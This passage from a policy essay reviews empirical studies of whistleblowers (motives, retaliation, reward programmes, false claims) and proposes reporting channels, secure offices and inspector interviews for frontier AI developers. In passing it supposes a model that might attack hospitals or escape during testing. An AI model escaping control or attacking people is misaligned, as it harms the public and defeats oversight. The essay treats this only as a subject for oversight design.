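| The whistleblower was an insider | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost a job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

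The figure for moral motives may be too high, since people prefer to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and published the evidence behind each judgement. They also cite *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, a study of 26 people who had reported drug companies. Those people stood to collect a share of any money the government recovered, but the motives they gave most often were integrity, justice and altruism.

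The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence on whether rewards bring more reports, because only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them.

Beri and Baker admit that their sample is small, favours famous cases, and includes only people whose reports succeeded. They think it understates how often whistleblowers seek anonymity, because a named person makes a better news story. To make up for the lack of failed reports, they collected information on colleagues who had stayed silent, but it was too patchy to publish.

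A sample like this can't show the effect of legal protection. Suppose 100 employees at a company with strong protection and 100 at a company with none discover similar wrongdoing. At the protected company, 40 report it and managers punish 10 of them. At the unprotected company, 10 report it and managers punish eight. Protection has quadrupled reports and cut the punishment rate from 80 percent to 25 percent. But if journalists mainly write about people who were punished, the lists of famous whistleblowers will contain 10 people from the protected company and eight from the other, all of whom suffered retaliation. Someone working from those lists would conclude that protection makes no difference.

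The study is better evidence that fear is common. At least 13 of the 30 feared retaliation and reported anyway, so it is reasonable to think that others felt the same fear and kept quiet. The study does not show how many of them a law would have reassured.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, compared industries in which whistleblowers can earn a reward with industries in which they usually can't. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and kept only those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They also removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, because they took these outcomes as signs of a weak claim. After further checks they had 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. None had reached a verdict, so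 some may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

The three economists read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. This was not always the person known as the whistleblower. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the executive famous for warning about the company's accounts.

The company's own managers or directors revealed the problem in 64 cases. Employees exposed 17 percent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Employees' true share may be higher, since some of the journalists probably had tips from inside the company.

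Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 percent of those in other industries. The US government pays for much of American healthcare, and under the False Claims Act a private person who sues over fraud against the government can keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues tested whether regulation or hierarchy could explain the gap instead. Employees in regulated industries in general were no more likely to expose fraud, and the gap remained after accounting for how hierarchical each industry was. Healthcare also had a smaller share of weak suits, which is evidence against the worry that rewards attract false claims.

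This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, since the published percentages imply only about nine employee cases among some 22 healthcare frauds. Healthcare workers may also feel a duty to patients that staff at a bank or power company don't feel towards customers.

The same data are very weak evidence on whether job protection brings more reports. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced it in 2002, the employees' share of exposed frauds fell from 18 to 13 percent. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping one's job is a small benefit to someone whose colleagues shun her, and no benefit if the company goes bankrupt. But the auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent at the same time. Because the shares must add up to 100, that rise alone would have cut the employees' share to about 14.5 percent. The rest of the drop is too small to mean much.

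### Later evidence on rewards

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. During that time, three appeals-court decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, for example by giving them more power in settlement talks. Each decision applied only in the court's own region, so the researchers could compare the change there with the change elsewhere, which brought the study closer to an experiment.

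Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits where the expected reward had risen. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 percent. If higher rewards had mainly attracted bad claims, those shares should have fallen. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have reported inside the company first.

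An early draft, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, was more sceptical. Only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the government, and only 30 percent of the suits settled, which the researchers thought might mean that many claims were meritless. Both versions could be right, because a programme can attract many weak suits overall while the extra suits brought in by a higher reward are better than average.

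Rewards may also help deter fraud. The accounting researcher Heemin Lee compared companies covered by state reward laws with other companies and concluded that such laws can have this effect, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* Whistleblowers also seem to strengthen the government's cases. In an early version of their research, summarised in Compliance Week's *Study*, Andrew Call and three colleagues found that penalties were 30 percent higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long when a whistleblower had helped. Some of that difference may arise because people are more willing to report the worst frauds.

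### What happens to the people who report

Of the 27 employees who exposed frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample, 10 concealed their identities. Among the 17 whose names became known, 82 percent said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Dey and colleagues found similar treatment in a much larger sample of employee lawsuits. More than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, and only 21 percent described no retaliation. Companies had opened an internal investigation in just 6 percent of cases. These figures rely on the employees' side of each lawsuit, and people who have lost their jobs have more reason to sue.

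Long-term outcomes were less bad. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. Even 10 years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6 percent (about $6,500) lower. These income figures are crude because they are based on the median income of each person's neighbourhood. The expected reward was about $140,000, more than 20 years of the estimated loss.

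That sum would do less for someone at a frontier developer. If she earned $300,000 a year, an 8.6 percent loss would be about $25,800 a year, and $140,000 would cover it for a little over five years. It would fall far short of the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk.

Few employees have won retaliation cases under Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly analysed more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the law's first three years. Only 3.6 percent of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5 percent of those who appealed succeeded. He blamed officials for reading the law's protections too narrowly and sometimes misapplying them.

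Some of the losing claims were surely weak, and an employee who settles can receive money without a ruling in her favour. The figures are also old. But they are a reason to worry about Grassley's AI bill, which would send employees to the same department first. The bill's burden-shifting rule would not help an employee if an official decides that the law doesn't cover her report.

### How rewards work, and why AI is a hard case

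A whistleblower seeking the SEC's reward of 10 to 30 percent submits a tip, anonymously if she uses a lawyer. SEC staff decide which tips to pursue. Awards are rare and take a long time. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, most of whom had probably reported in earlier years.

The False Claims Act gives the whistleblower more control, because she files the lawsuit herself. The Justice Department investigates while the case is secret, then decides whether to join. If it declines, she may continue alone. Three whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but their cases took five to 10 years.

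Both programmes pay whistleblowers a share of the money a wrongdoer has to hand over, so they can't reward a warning about conduct that breaks no law. The tester who thought a model might attack hospitals would earn nothing, because nobody could fine her company. A breach of SB 53 could lead to a fine, but the maximum is $1 million and the law offers no reward. Even if legislators added a reward on the SEC's terms, which cap it at 30 percent, a whistleblower could receive at most $300,000. At that rate, paying someone $2 million, about what Kokotajlo stood to lose, would require a fine of nearly $6.7 million.

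Beri and Baker want legislators to set AI fines high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the rules, and to consider giving whistleblowers more than the SEC's 30 percent. They add that the reward must always be smaller than the fine. Otherwise an employee and her company could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the larger reward and share the profit.

Percentage rewards could also give AI employees a reason to wait while a danger grows, because they pay more for a bigger violation. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but a delay of a few weeks that is harmless in a fraud case could leave no time to stop an AI release.

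A government could instead pay a fixed sum for any serious warning it confirms. In the tester's case, inspectors could repeat her experiment and see whether the model escaped. They would have more trouble confirming a warning about poor judgement or a rushed schedule, the kind OpenAI's employees sent to executives in 2026.

Money could also weaken the moral motives that seem to drive most whistleblowers. According to Beri and Baker, the experimental evidence on this conflicts, but rewards make people more likely to report overall.

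### The costs of more reporting

#### Stolen secrets and model weights

An employee could copy secret files and claim that she was collecting evidence. Model weights are the most serious case, since anyone who obtained them could run the model without its safeguards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar risk from outside reviewers. It cites 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but without the number of third parties involved, we can't calculate a rate.

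Whistleblowers rarely need to disclose model weights to support their claims. A log entry is usually enough to show that a test went unmonitored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies and inspectors agree in advance on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a violation and tell inspectors where to look, but could not transfer models, data or code.

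The proposal was written for treaties between states, but a domestic law could use the same limit and withdraw protection from anyone who ignored it. But a company might then alter its records before the inspectors arrived, so the office receiving reports would need the power to immediately order the company to preserve them.

#### Dangerous details in public

Someone who reports that a model gives good instructions for making a weapon might include the instructions in the report. If a newspaper or website publishes them, nobody can make them secret again. People who think every official route is closed may go to the press even without legal protection.

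The best response is to make official reporting channels work. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent made their final report to someone outside it. Some of them would probably have stopped earlier if a manager had fixed the problem. The 83 percent figure is probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because the sample favours famous cases and people rarely become famous for reporting a problem that their company quietly fixes.

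#### False alarms

Rodrigues (2022), writing about financial fraud, criticises legislators for largely ignoring the question of how many meritless claims a society should accept in return for useful ones. The SEC's experience suggests that sorting tips is a bigger burden than dealing with malicious ones. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC's whistleblower programme had only 30 to 50 people to handle tens of thousands of tips a year. At the 2024 volume, that is at least 500 tips per person. Deliberate abuse seems to be rarer. *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting*, an article by a whistleblower law firm on JD Supra, identifies only a handful of people whom the SEC has barred from the programme for frivolous claims, including one who had filed more than 1,600 award applications. However, the firm has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the SEC bars people only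 in extreme cases.

Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as the authorities don't act on them. If companies expected fines whether or not they obeyed the law, they would have less reason to obey it.

AI warnings may be harder to sort than fraud tips because many of them are predictions. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings a year, and 10 of them describe a serious danger. Its staff select nine of those 10, but also 5 percent of the other 990, which is about 50. Only about 15 percent of the selected warnings would then describe a serious danger. Those 50 mistakes a year are tolerable if the next step is to ask the company for records, but not if it is to stop a training run.

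Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, then ask for more intrusive access. They would demand a pause only in extreme cases.

#### Reports as a defence against dismissal

Employers fear that staff facing dismissal will make reports to protect themselves, but this is hard to test. Dyck and colleagues found wrongful-dismissal suits in 29 percent of the cases with a named employee, and couldn't tell whether the company had fired people for reporting or people had reported in revenge for being fired. At least a third of the famous whistleblowers had a grudge, according to Beri and Baker.

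A report made out of a grudge can still be true, and someone who feels badly treated may be the only person willing to make it. An investigator can check the facts without determining the reporter's motive. The law can also treat the reporter's dismissal as a separate question. Under burden shifting, a company that recorded an employee's poor performance before she made her report has a good chance of showing that it would have dismissed her anyway.

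The company still needs better records, though, and some managers will keep a bad employee to avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 suggest that good records would also help an honest employer whose motives outsiders doubt.

#### Less candour inside companies

If any colleague might report a conversation to the government, staff may stop putting doubts in writing, and managers may invite fewer people to difficult meetings. This could harm safety work, which depends on people admitting early that something looks wrong.

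Business groups make the related argument that rewards encourage employees to bypass their employers. The Institute for Legal Reform, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, says this in *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), which would cap all rewards at $15 million and limit them to 10 percent for people who sue without first reporting internally. Dey and colleagues found that higher rewards did not reduce internal reporting among people who eventually sued, which weakens the argument. But they couldn't see complaints that never reached the government, and they didn't measure how openly colleagues talked to each other.

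Employees may also hold back when an outside reviewer asks questions, and Homewood and colleagues describe several reasons why. Staff may fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. A written record that the company knew of a danger could also be used against it in a negligence case. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which people were more willing to be dishonest as a group when they shared the reward. Employees who all own equity in the same developer are in a similar position.

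Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies tell staff exactly what they may discuss with a reviewer, as the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI also requested. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance. I would be more cautious about those, because a team that earns a bonus for having no violations has a new reason not to report one.

### Designs that lower the costs

#### A secure government office

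Encryption protects a message in transit, but an employer can still read the message if it can see the employee's screen or controls her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employees report in person, in an inspector-controlled building near the company. The company would have to send relevant staff there regularly, whether or not they had anything to report, and every visit would last the same time, so the employer couldn't tell from the visits who had made a report.

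Inspectors would also have to keep the reports secure, since an office holding information about several developers' weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. Beri and Baker recommend strong cybersecurity and enough staff to handle the tips. Neither measure helps if the official in charge is loyal to the person accused, so employees would still need a choice of whom to report to.

#### Anonymous two-way channels

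An anonymous letter is hard to investigate because investigators can't ask the writer questions. Two-way channels, like the one the EU's AI Office runs, let an investigator ask which log to check and let the employee learn what came of the report. They could also reduce false alarms, since a few questions may reveal a misunderstanding before anyone contacts the company.

They might also keep some material out of the press. All four people who sought anonymity in Beri and Baker's sample gave material to journalists or WikiLeaks, and the authorities later identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner. An official channel can't guarantee anonymity either if only a few people could have known what the employee reports.

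#### Independent advice

Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office include advisers who help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the rules. Employees may need this help when they are least able to think clearly. Half of the 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

Good advisers would turn away some mistaken reports and help people leave out secrets they don't need to disclose. But an employee has to describe the problem to get advice, and that conversation could breach her confidentiality agreement. A lawyer is the safest choice under present law. Legislators could protect conversations with the office's advisers in the same way and treat their written opinion as proof of reasonable cause, so an employee who followed it would not lose her case just because a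 judge later disagreed.

#### Interviews by inspectors

Inspectors could also question staff directly instead of waiting for someone to come forward. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the questions to subjects agreed in advance. Employees could compare what the company had declared with what they knew from their own work. An engineer who did not know that anything was wrong could still notice that the declared training run was not the one she had worked on.

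One proposal describes a simple way for an employee to check her company's declaration without revealing secrets. The company loads the declaration onto a computer, and she reads the parts relevant to her job. Representatives of the company and the inspectors sit in the same room, but neither can see her screen. This assures the company that the inspectors haven't read its code, and the inspectors that the company can't see what she is checking.

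Interviews of this kind are feasible at the scale of a frontier developer. The largest team Baker and colleagues counted was the 1,254 contributors Google DeepMind listed for its original Gemini model. Interviewing each person for 20 minutes would take about 418 hours, or a little over 10 weeks for one full-time interviewer.

Routine interviews also remove much of the risk of speaking, because the company can't tell who said what. They work less well if the company chooses who is interviewed, loyal employees agree to lie, or managers divide the work so finely that nobody knows enough to notice a false declaration. Baker and colleagues add that automation could leave inspectors with fewer people to interview.
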